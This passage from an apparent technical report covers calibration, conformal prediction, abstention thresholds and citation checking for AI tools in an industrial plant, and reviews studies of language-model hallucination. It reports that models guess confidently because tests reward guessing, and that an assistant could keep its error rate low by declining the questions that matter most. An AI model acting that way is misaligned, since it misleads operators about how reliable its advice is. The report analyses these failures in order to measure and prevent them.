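which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. The true chance of being right is therefore the best number to state. However, training of this kind uses a particular set of questions, and nothing guarantees that the percentages will also be right for questions about a plant's procedures.

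### Agreement among repeated answers

If the assistant gives different temperature limits each time an operator asks, the operator has good reason to doubt all of them. *Semantic entropy* measures this kind of inconsistency. The owner runs the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. A second language model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together only if each logically implies the other. For example, an answer with all four restart conditions implies that the first three are required, but an answer with only the first three doesn't imply the fourth, so the two belong in different groups.

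If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. For example, if six of ten answers give 60 °C, three give 65 °C and one gives 80 °C, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them. Either way, the result isn't a probability, so the owner needs to test the assistant on questions with known answers to find out how often it is right at each level of entropy.

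The main weakness of this method is that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. For example, if the assistant's source is an outdated copy of the procedure, every run will repeat the outdated limit. In the earlier example of 100 questions with ten runs each, the assistant got four questions wrong every time. If it gave the same wrong answer to a question in all ten runs, the semantic entropy for that question is zero, the same as for the 92 questions it always got right. The method would then catch only the other four questions, where half the runs were wrong.

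Long answers are also a problem because two of them rarely mean exactly the same thing. Developers can split an answer into separate claims, generate questions about each claim, and average the entropy over those questions. *SeSE* notes that this requires extra assumptions and computation. Like citations, the resulting scores can't show that an answer left out a condition.

### How the language-model methods compare

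Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using four models from 2025 and 500 questions from each of four public question sets. Methods that rely on repetition used five answers per question. For the three sets with open questions, another language model marked each answer correct or incorrect. The results below are averages over these three sets and all four models. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one. The calibration gap is the average distance between the stated probability and the share of correct answers.

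| Method | Discrimination | Calibration gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt expressed in words, asked once | 70% | 25 |
| One answer with a percentage, asked once | 72% | 23 |
| Several answers with percentages adding up to 100%, asked once | 77% | 14 |
| The same, combined over five runs | 83% | 9 |
| Semantic entropy over five runs | 76% | 16 |

Asking the model to weigh several answers helped, and so did repeating the question. Semantic entropy was slightly worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than a single request for several answers, even though it took five runs. Its calibration gap is harder to compare because Wang and Zhang had to convert the entropies into probabilities.

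The individual results behind these averages vary widely. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, answered 26% of the difficult questions in one set correctly, with a calibration gap of 64 points when it gave a single percentage. GPT-5-mini answered 96% of an easier set correctly, with a gap of 1 point. Combining five runs, which can improve another model's percentages, increased GPT-5-mini's gap to 11 points, probably because a few inconsistent answers lowered probabilities that had been about right.

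Combinations of methods also did well. One of the best compares the percentage for an answer with the percentages for competing answers. Suppose the assistant gives 60 °C a probability of 90% and 65 °C a probability of 80%. Because they can't both be right, the method divides 90 by the total of 170 to get 53%, then averages this with a measure of agreement among repeated answers. Having several copies of a model discuss a question was less successful, partly because the majority could sway the minority away from a correct answer. Wang and Zhang also report earlier work in which comparing answers with those of a different model added useful information, even when the other model was weaker. That offers some protection against the repeated error, as long as the second model doesn't make it too.

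The question sets cover trivia, questions that combine several facts, conversations about a passage, and common misconceptions. None of them deals with a safety task. The ranking of methods is a reasonable guide to what the assistant's owner should try first, but the percentages can't be applied to questions about restarting a pump, so the owner has to measure them on the plant's own questions.

### Split conformal prediction

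All the methods so far produce a number that may not match the tool's errors. *Conformal prediction* takes such a number from any model and turns it into a set or interval that contains the true answer in a guaranteed share of cases, called the coverage. The most common version is split conformal prediction.

Suppose a tool estimates the length of a defect from a radiograph, and the owner wants intervals that contain the true length 90% of the time.

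1. The developer finishes training the model and then leaves it unchanged.
2. The owner collects 99 new defects, known as the calibration cases, and measures their true lengths.
3. For each one, the owner computes an error score, here the distance between the estimated and the true length.
4. The owner sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 1.2 mm.
5. For each new defect, the tool reports its estimate plus or minus 1.2 mm.

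With *n* calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

To see why this works, imagine adding the new defect's unknown error score to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new defect from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in exactly those cases the interval contains the true length. (With tied scores, the chance can be slightly higher.)

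The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, even error scores that are pure noise give the correct coverage, but the resulting sets are too large to be useful. If the score is the simple distance, a blurred film gets the same 1.2 mm as a sharp one, but dividing each distance by the model's estimate of its uncertainty gives wider intervals for difficult films.

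### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases drawn independently from the same population meet this condition, but films from a new workshop or films taken after the X-ray source has started to fade do not.

Small differences between calibration and use can matter. Angelopoulos and Bates give a theorem that bounds the resulting loss of coverage. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the two, the theorem guarantees coverage of only about 80% instead of 90%.

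The owner can correct for some known differences by giving the calibration cases unequal weights. If half of them have thick walls but only 5% of the plant's welds do, each thick-walled case gets a weight of 0.1 (5% / 50%) and each thin-walled one a weight of 1.9 (95% / 50%). This works only if the relationship between films and defects is otherwise the same in the calibration cases as at the plant. Weighting also loses information, because 1,000 cases with these weights carry about as much as 550 with equal weights.

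Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all the sets of calibration cases the owner might have collected, but the owner has only one set and uses its cut-off for years. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the coverage as α(1 − α) / (*n* + 2). With 99 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and there is a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. With 1,000 cases, there is about a 96% chance that the true coverage is between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

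Checking the coverage afterwards adds more random error, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If the owner sets a cut-off using 99 cases and checks it on another 100, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

An owner who wants assurance about the specific cut-off in use can set it higher. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to calculate the higher value. With 99 cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 95% confidence that the coverage is 90% or more. Reactor analysts use the same kind of reasoning to draw a conclusion from the hottest of 59 simulation runs.

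### How average coverage can mislead

For the weld tool, the prediction set can contain "sound", "defective", both or neither. The error score is 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the correct answer. Since 99 welds in 100 are sound, sound welds almost entirely determine the cut-off. A random sample of 99 welds has a 37% chance of including no defective weld.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.04, so the set includes only answers to which the tool gives a probability of at least 96%. The tool gives "sound" that probability for 91% of sound welds, but never gives "defective" that probability for a defective weld. In a year, the set contains the truth for 18,018 of the 19,800 sound welds but for none of the 200 defective ones, which matter most. Overall coverage is still 90.1%, so the tool meets its target.

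Most of those 200 sets would be empty, and an inspector might treat an empty set as a warning. But the 90% figure doesn't guarantee that they will be empty. Some versions of the method avoid empty sets by adding the most probable answer, which here would label every defective weld as sound if its stated probability of a defect was below 50%.

*Class-conditional* conformal prediction solves this by using a separate cut-off for each true answer. The owner collects defective and sound welds separately, computes a cut-off for each group, and includes an answer in the set if its score is within that answer's cut-off. Vovk notes that this lets the owner control the equivalents of misses and false alarms. Suppose the owner wants the set to include the true answer for 95% of defective welds and 97% of sound ones. The set then includes "defective" when the tool's stated probability of a defect is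 5% or more, and "sound" when it is below 10%. In a year, the inspector would see the following sets.

| Stated probability of a defect | Prediction set | Defective welds | Sound welds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Sound | 10 | 18,612 |
| 5% to 10% | Sound or defective | 10 | 594 |
| 10% or more | Defective | 180 | 594 |

The sets now include the true condition of 190 of the 200 defective welds. However, the welds given the set "defective" are the same ones the tool flagged at its 10% threshold, and only 23% of them are defective. The 95% guarantee is the chance that the set includes a weld's true condition, given that condition. An inspector who reads it as a 95% chance that a weld marked "defective" has a defect will greatly overestimate that chance.

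However, this approach requires more defective welds. A 95% target needs at least 19. With fewer, the rank in the formula exceeds the number of scores, so the tool has to include "defective" in every set. Collecting 99 defective welds takes about six months of ordinary films.

### Limiting omissions by the procedure assistant

Prediction sets suit a tool with two possible answers better than an assistant that writes free text. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extension, *conformal risk control*, that limits other kinds of error, provided the error shrinks as the output grows. For the procedure assistant, the error could be the share of restart conditions missing from the passages it shows. The assistant shows every passage with a relevance score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold adds passages and reduces omissions.

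With *n* calibration questions and a target of α, the owner lowers the threshold until the average share of missing conditions on those questions is at most α − (1 − α) / *n*. For 99 questions and a target of 5%, this limit is 4.0%. If operators' questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, the expected share of missing conditions on operators' questions is at most 5%.

The 5% target is also an average, so if every procedure had four conditions, the assistant could meet it while omitting one condition in every fifth answer. Exchangeability is much harder to defend here than for films from three named workshops, because operators can ask about anything.

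### Why no method can guarantee every case

An inspector would prefer a guarantee about the film on the screen to one about films in general. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients and still wrong for every patient under 25.

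Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. When inputs almost never repeat exactly, as with radiographs, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for each input must include each possible answer at least 95% of the time. For the weld tool, at least 90% of the sets would have to contain both "sound" and "defective". For a tool that predicts a number, the intervals would have an infinite average length.

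This is because the owner has never seen this exact film before. Inferring anything about it from other films requires assuming that similar films have similar answers, and a method that makes no assumptions can't rule out that this film is an exception. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't affect average coverage, so the 90% in the earlier examples still holds.

One compromise is to ask for 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Raising the overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better, and the intervals are usually far too wide to be useful.

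The owner can name the important groups in advance and calibrate separately for each one. Each group needs its own cases, as with separate limits on the miss rate, so there can be only a few groups. Collecting 99 defective welds for each of 15 groups would take more than seven years.

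## Checking that stated uncertainty matches the errors

The owner cannot check a stated 20% probability of a defect on a single film, because the weld is either defective or sound. They have to collect many films with similar stated probabilities, use the reference answers to find what fraction of the welds are defective, and compare that fraction with the stated probabilities.

### Reliability diagrams

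A reliability diagram shows this comparison across the range of stated probabilities. The owner sorts the films into bands by stated probability and plots one point for each band, with the band's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its welds that were defective on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random error.

Suppose the weld tool gives these results in a year.

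| Stated probability of a defect | Welds | Average stated probability | Defective welds | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 18,622 | 0.24% | 10 | 0.05% |
| 5% to 10% | 604 | 7% | 10 | 1.7% |
| 10% to 50% | 524 | 27% | 40 | 7.6% |
| 50% or more | 250 | 85% | 140 | 56% |

All four points lie below the diagonal, so the tool overstates the chance of a defect in every band. Its stated probabilities add up to 441 defective welds, but there were only 200. The tool also doesn't meet the owner's calibration claim, which allows an observed share between 3.5% and 14% for the band from 5% to 10%.

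The two lowest bands contain 96% of the welds and all 20 of the missed defects, but ordinary axes would squeeze them into one corner of the diagram. Logarithmic axes, with equal distances between 0.1%, 1% and 10%, make them visible.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed figures:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*s*ᵦ − *o*ᵦ|,

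where band *b* has *n*ᵦ of the *N* cases, an average stated probability *s*ᵦ and an observed share *o*ᵦ. For the weld tool, the ECE is 1.2 percentage points. That sounds excellent, but when the tool states 85%, only 56% of the welds are defective. This gap of 29 points hardly affects the average because the band contains only 250 of the 20,000 welds.

The result also depends on where the owner draws the bands. Suppose the tool gives 500 films a 5% probability of showing defects, and 15% of them do. It gives another 500 films a 15% probability, and 5% of them show defects. In a single band from 0% to 20%, the average stated probability and the actual defect rate are both 10%, so the gap is zero. If the owner splits that band at 10%, the gap is 10 percentage points in each half.

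Narrower bands reveal such errors but contain fewer answers, so random error makes the ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives answers with stated probabilities close to 80%. With 10 answers in each band, the ECE will average about 10 points from chance alone. With 1,000 answers in each band, it will average about 1 point. An ECE from a small test is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The owner can simulate many tests in which the stated probabilities are exactly right and check whether the tool's actual ECE is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones.

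### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The useless tool that gives every weld a 1% probability has an ECE of zero, so it scores better than the weld tool on this measure. The owner therefore has to report discrimination as well, and can add a score that reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability of a defect and *y* is 1 for a defective weld and 0 for a sound one. The *logarithmic score* is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the tool gave to the true condition. Lower scores are better for both. Statisticians call both scores "proper" because a tool gets its best average score by stating the true probability.

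The table compares four tools, using each band's average stated probability for every weld in that band. The corrected weld tool states each band's observed share instead.

| Tool | ECE, in points | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0% for every weld | 1 | 0.0100 | Infinite | 50% |
| States 1% for every weld | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 50% |
| Weld tool | 1.2 | 0.0080 | 0.031 | 97% |
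| Weld tool, corrected | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.022 | 97% |

A Brier score of 0.0099 looks close to perfect only because defects are rare. A score becomes informative when the owner reports it next to that of a tool that always states the average defect rate. The weld tool's Brier score is 0.0080, and the correction removes the 0.0021 that is due to poor calibration. The corrected tool's ECE is necessarily zero because the correction was derived from the same films used to test it, so the owner has to repeat the test on new films.

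The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to defects the tool confidently misses, which are the errors an inspector should fear most. If the tool gives a defective weld a 0.1% probability of being defective, the Brier penalty is 0.998. Lowering that probability to 0.001% raises the Brier penalty only to about 1, but raises the logarithmic penalty from 6.9 to 11.5. However, the whole logarithmic score becomes infinite if the tool gives a probability of exactly 0% to even one weld labeled defective, and that label might be a mistake in the reference answers.

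### How many cases each band needs

Let *p* be the true share of correct answers in a band. To estimate it to within a margin *d* at a 95% confidence level, the owner needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent cases. Suppose the procedure assistant gives some answers a stated probability of 95%, and the owner wants to know whether 95% of them are right, give or take 2 percentage points. The formula gives 457 answers. Ten bands of that size would require 4,570 answers, each with a reference answer, and most tools produce few answers in some of the bands.

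When defects are rare, even a year's films may be too few to estimate the defect rate precisely. The lowest band in the weld tool's diagram has 18,622 welds, but only 10 are defective. The 95% confidence interval for its defect rate is 0.026% to 0.099%, so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower limit.

### Subgroups and decision thresholds

Errors in different groups can cancel out when the groups are combined. Suppose a tool gives each of 600 weld films a 10% probability of showing a defect, and 60 of the welds are defective. Half the films show thin-walled pipe, with 6 defects (2%), and half show thick-walled pipe, with 54 (18%). The tool is badly calibrated for both kinds of pipe, even though the combined rate matches the stated probability. The same can happen with groups of patients. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers evidence on whether a device benefits groups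 defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age similarly, and a risk score that is too low for one of these groups would work against similar benefit.

The owner should list the subgroups before the test and keep the list short, because even a perfectly calibrated tool has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at a 95% confidence level.

Calibration matters most where a small change in the stated probability changes what someone does. If the weld tool states 85% when the true figure is 56%, the inspector examines the weld closely either way. But an error near the threshold for a second inspection causes films to miss an inspection they need or get one they don't. Overall scores give little weight to errors near that threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that proper scores are mixtures of scores for single thresholds. The Brier score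 weights every threshold from 0% to 100% equally, so errors near a threshold of 0.2% barely affect it. The owner should therefore choose extra test films with stated probabilities just above and just below the threshold in use, and report the results for those films separately.

### When the defect rate changes

A tool can lose its calibration even if neither the software nor the appearance of the welds changes. Suppose the developer calibrated a tool on 1,000 films, of which 200 (20%) showed defects. The tool gave 100 films an 80% probability of showing a defect, and 80 of them did. It therefore gave this probability to 40% of the defective welds (80 of 200) and 2.5% of the sound ones (20 of 800).

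At the plant, 1% of welds are defective, so 10,000 films include 100 defective welds and 9,900 sound ones. If defective and sound welds each look the same on film as before, the tool gives an 80% chance of a defect for 40 of the defective welds and about 248 of the sound ones. Only 40 of these 288 welds are defective, so the correct figure is about 14%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability of a defect divided by the probability of no defect:

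correct odds = stated odds × (new defect odds / old defect odds).

Here the defect odds fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 99, so the owner divides every stated odds by 24.75.

| Stated probability | Correct probability at a 1% defect rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 99% | 80% |

This is the same adjustment as subtracting a constant from the gap between a classifier's raw scores, so discrimination doesn't change.

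The rule can also help diagnose miscalibration. In the weld tool's reliability diagram, the stated odds are about 4.5 times the observed odds in all four bands. A changed defect rate would produce a constant ratio like this, and the ratio suggests that about 4% of the welds in the calibration data were defective. If the tool's stated probabilities had been too extreme in both directions, temperature scaling would have been a better correction.

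The owner has to know the plant's defect rate to apply the rule. If the rate were 2% instead of 1%, the tool's stated 80% would correspond to an actual probability of about 25%. The rule also fails if the kinds of defects have changed. If the rate rises because a new welder leaves a kind of flaw that was not in the training films, no constant will correct the probabilities.

### Calibration under other kinds of shift

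In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared the calibration of several methods on photographs that they distorted in steps, for example by blurring them. Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs, but ensembles were clearly better on heavily distorted ones. Good calibration on ordinary films is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on films from a failing X-ray source. The weld tool's owner could run a similar test by darkening and blurring films, and by calibrating the tool on films from two workshops and testing it on films from the third.

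Even a change from one set of short factual questions to another can matter for language models. Moon asked small open models whether their own answers were true, and used questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, to convert the results into probabilities. A separate program then withheld answers whose probability fell below a threshold. When Moon applied the same conversion to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, this method scored worse at a 75% threshold than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

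### When a tool should decline to answer

Once stated probabilities are reliable, the owner can use them to decide when the tool should give no advice. The right threshold depends on how much harm the errors would cause.

Suppose a missed defect costs as much as 500 second inspections, and a second inspection always finds the defect. If a weld has a probability *p* of being defective, accepting the verdict "sound" without a second inspection has an expected cost of 500*p* inspections, while a second inspection costs 1. The verdict may therefore stand only if *p* is below 1/500, or 0.2%. Moon traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work. If the second inspection finds only half the defects, it is worth half as much, and the limit rises to 0.4%.

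The 0.2% limit applies to correct probabilities. Because the weld tool overstates the odds about 4.5 times, it reports a true probability of 0.2% as about 0.9%. An owner who applied the limit to the uncorrected figures would pay for many unnecessary inspections. If a tool understated the odds, the same mistake would cause the owner to miss defects.

The zero-failure formula requires a sample of 1,497 welds below the limit with no defects to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.2% of such welds are defective. This result describes the group's average defect rate, so if most of the welds had stated probabilities near 0.01%, the test would provide little evidence about those at 0.19%.

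A fair test near the limit has to use many more than 1,497 welds and allow some defects. If the owner took all 1,497 from the range between 0.1% and 0.2% and the tool were perfectly calibrated, about 0.15% of them would be defective, and the chance of finding none would be only 11%.

### Plotting the error rate against the answer rate

The easiest way to compare thresholds is to plot the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions the tool answers (the answer rate). Researchers often call these quantities "selective risk" and "coverage", though coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction. Suppose the owner asks the procedure assistant 1,000 questions and lets it answer only when its stated probability is above a set minimum.

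| Minimum stated probability | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 70% | 80% | 32 | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 5 | 1% |

If the stated probabilities contained no information, the error rate would stay at about 10% at every answer rate. The plot shows only discrimination, so it can't replace a reliability diagram. Its low end is uncertain because it is based on few errors. With 5 wrong answers in 500, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

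An assistant can reach a low error rate by declining to answer the questions that matter most. If the 500 declined questions include nearly all those about restarting equipment after a fault, the 1% is its error rate on routine questions. The owner should report the answer rate separately for each kind of question. Misra and colleagues recommend that evaluations of industrial advice include calibration and a curve of this kind. They also warn that operators may ignore correct advice if it is given with too little confidence.

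### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both contribute to confident false answers. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can also be used to classify statements as true or false, and that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. A pressure limit that appears in only one plant's procedure is more like a birthday, which is one reason to have the assistant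 look it up.

Later training should teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but common tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit.

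Their proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. With a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. The procedure assistant's owner could work backwards from costs. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

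OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a revised argument and an experiment. In February 2026, the researchers gave four models the 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong and declined answers below follow from the published scores.

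| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% |

The safeguard reduced the number of wrong answers but also lowered every model's share of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the stated penalty for an error was 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

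Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. The older o4-mini gave 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong answers, and GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it answered 97% of the questions and got 79% of those answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini answered 37% and got 57% of those wrong. GPT-5-mini is more cautious, but it is still wrong more often than right when it does answer. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so these figures can't be applied to questions about a plant's procedures.

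Operators may see only the wording of an answer, without a number for its uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined that wording in five models with publicly available weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and two versions of Google's Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). On 30 and 31 May 2026, they asked each model 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference removed. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" An operator who asks for the maximum temperature without naming the tank leaves out the same kind of information.

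The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39% on the full questions to 52% on the incomplete ones. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Discrimination between right and wrong answers based on their wording was 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Only about 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

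Sadi and colleagues ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them look worse than they would in practice. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, but excluding them gives a similar rise in errors, from 34% to 49%. The raters at first marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers, even though they agreed closely with each other. The researchers had to relabel 247 responses. An owner testing whether a tool declines to answer needs scoring rules that count declining as a separate outcome.

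A system can look up documents before answering and still be overconfident. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 32 percentage points for a system that works this way, as the procedure assistant does. The system stated probabilities above 80% for many of its wrong answers. It also sometimes declined questions that it answered correctly on other attempts, so declining didn't reliably indicate that it couldn't answer.

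A low expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't show that the tool gives its operators correct answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong, and always states 0% confidence, has an ECE of zero.

### Replies to the argument about guessing

The SimpleQA experiment shows that a penalty for errors makes a useful safeguard look better in a test, but it does not show the other part of the argument, that developers would train more cautious models if the popular tests changed. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, because users rarely say how certain an answer has to be.

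Test scores may also be only one cause of overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that common scoring methods reward guessing, but adds that developers train models on human preferences, and people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones. Moon's measurements fit this explanation. Across four families of small open models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 percentage points higher after the preference stage of training than before it. He compared published versions of the models rather than training them himself, so something else in that stage could have caused the increase.

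Moon tested whether models obey a stated threshold, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The models declined many more questions when explicitly given the option to abstain, but the threshold itself then had almost no effect. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than 1 percentage point.

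Without the line, some models declined questions at a low threshold and answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if the model's estimate of its chance of being correct stays the same. This affected up to 40% of the questions for one version. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

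The four larger models in the *Nature* experiment did better. With one exception, they declined more questions as the threshold rose, but far too few to avoid negative scores. A high rate of declining is therefore not evidence that the procedure assistant accounts for the risk of being wrong. The owner should ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that when the assistant declines a question at one threshold, it also declines it at every higher one.

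Researchers have tried several ways to improve this behaviour. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged but adds a reward for declining and a penalty for errors to its instructions. According to Moon's summary, the reward had far more effect than the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with a fixed penalty builds in one attitude to risk, which can't suit every user. It instead trains models to adjust to whatever threshold the user states. Moon's attempts at such training, on a single 7-billion-parameter model, gave inconsistent results at thresholds the model hadn't seen in training.

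An owner who can't change the model can use a conventional program to decide when to show its answers. The assistant gives a probability with each answer, and the program withholds the answer if the probability is below the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the answer rate. When Moon set up such a program using labelled answers to the test questions themselves, the program clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. The program relies on accurate probabilities, so the owner has to calibrate them on questions about the plant's own procedures.

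## Showing the basis of the advice

When a tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. That figure doesn't explain why the tool gave a particular answer, so an operator who doubts the answer has nothing to examine. The owner can provide material to examine in three forms, all of which people call "transparency".

| | What it contains | What a reviewer can check | What stays open |
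|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the tool | Training and test data, measured performance, known limits | Whether the plant's cases resemble those the owner tested | Whether the answer on the screen is right |
| Evidence for one recommendation | Cited passages, measurements, rules | Whether the evidence is genuine and supports the recommendation | Whether something relevant is missing |
| Account of the model's computation | Heat maps, lists of influential inputs, written reasoning | Whether the output depended on something irrelevant, such as a film marker | How often the tool is wrong |

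An account of the model's computation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually determined the output. An operator can check cited evidence without knowing how the model came to cite it. For example, the operator can read the cited passage of a procedure to see whether it permits restarting a pump. The FDA's criterion that a professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation is mainly about evidence of this kind.

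### Documents about the tool

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, limitations and performance. The FDA includes an example in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The weld tool's card would give the number of training and test films for each workshop, wall thickness and defect type. It would also give the miss and false alarm rates with confidence intervals, the flagging threshold and the software version.

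A reviewer can compare the card with the test report and the plant's records. For example, if the plant has welds 27 mm thick and the card lists no test films between 25 and 30 mm, the reviewer can identify that gap in testing without examining the tool's outputs.

The procedure assistant's card will be incomplete because vendors of commercial language models rarely publish their training data. The owner can document only its own tests, the procedures that the assistant searches and the instructions it works under.

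### Four checks on a citation

Suppose the procedure assistant shows an operator advice that a pump may restart once the suction pressure exceeds 2 bar, with a citation to section 4.2. The owner has to test four things.

The passage has to exist. A conventional program can search the procedure for the quoted words and block the answer if they aren't there.

The document also has to be current and apply to this pump, not a similar one in another unit. A program can check the revision number against the plant's document register, provided that someone keeps the register up to date.

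The cited passage has to support the statement, and a person usually has to judge whether it does. Testers should first split the answer into individual claims, because a single citation often follows a sentence that makes two. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes this kind of check for medical answers, since a model that works from retrieved documents can still add false statements. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbots that answered patients' questions about surgery, two reviewers recorded separately whether each cited source was genuine and whether it contained the information. This separation matters because a genuine source that lacks the information is harder to catch than an invented one, since an operator who opens the link sees a real procedure and may not read on.

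Finally, the assistant must not have left out a passage that changes the answer. For example, an answer might omit a caution, six pages after the cited passage, that forbids restarting the pump within 15 minutes of a trip. Every citation would pass the other checks, but an operator who followed the answer could damage the motor. Testers can't find this error by checking only the answer and its citations, so engineers have to list every passage that bears on each test question, including cautions and exceptions, before they see what the assistant wrote.

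The owner therefore needs to know both what share of the assistant's citations are correct and what share of the relevant passages it cites. Suppose 100 test questions have four relevant passages each, and the assistant cites 300 of the 400 passages, all correctly. Its citations are 100% accurate, but it has omitted 25% of the passages the operators needed.

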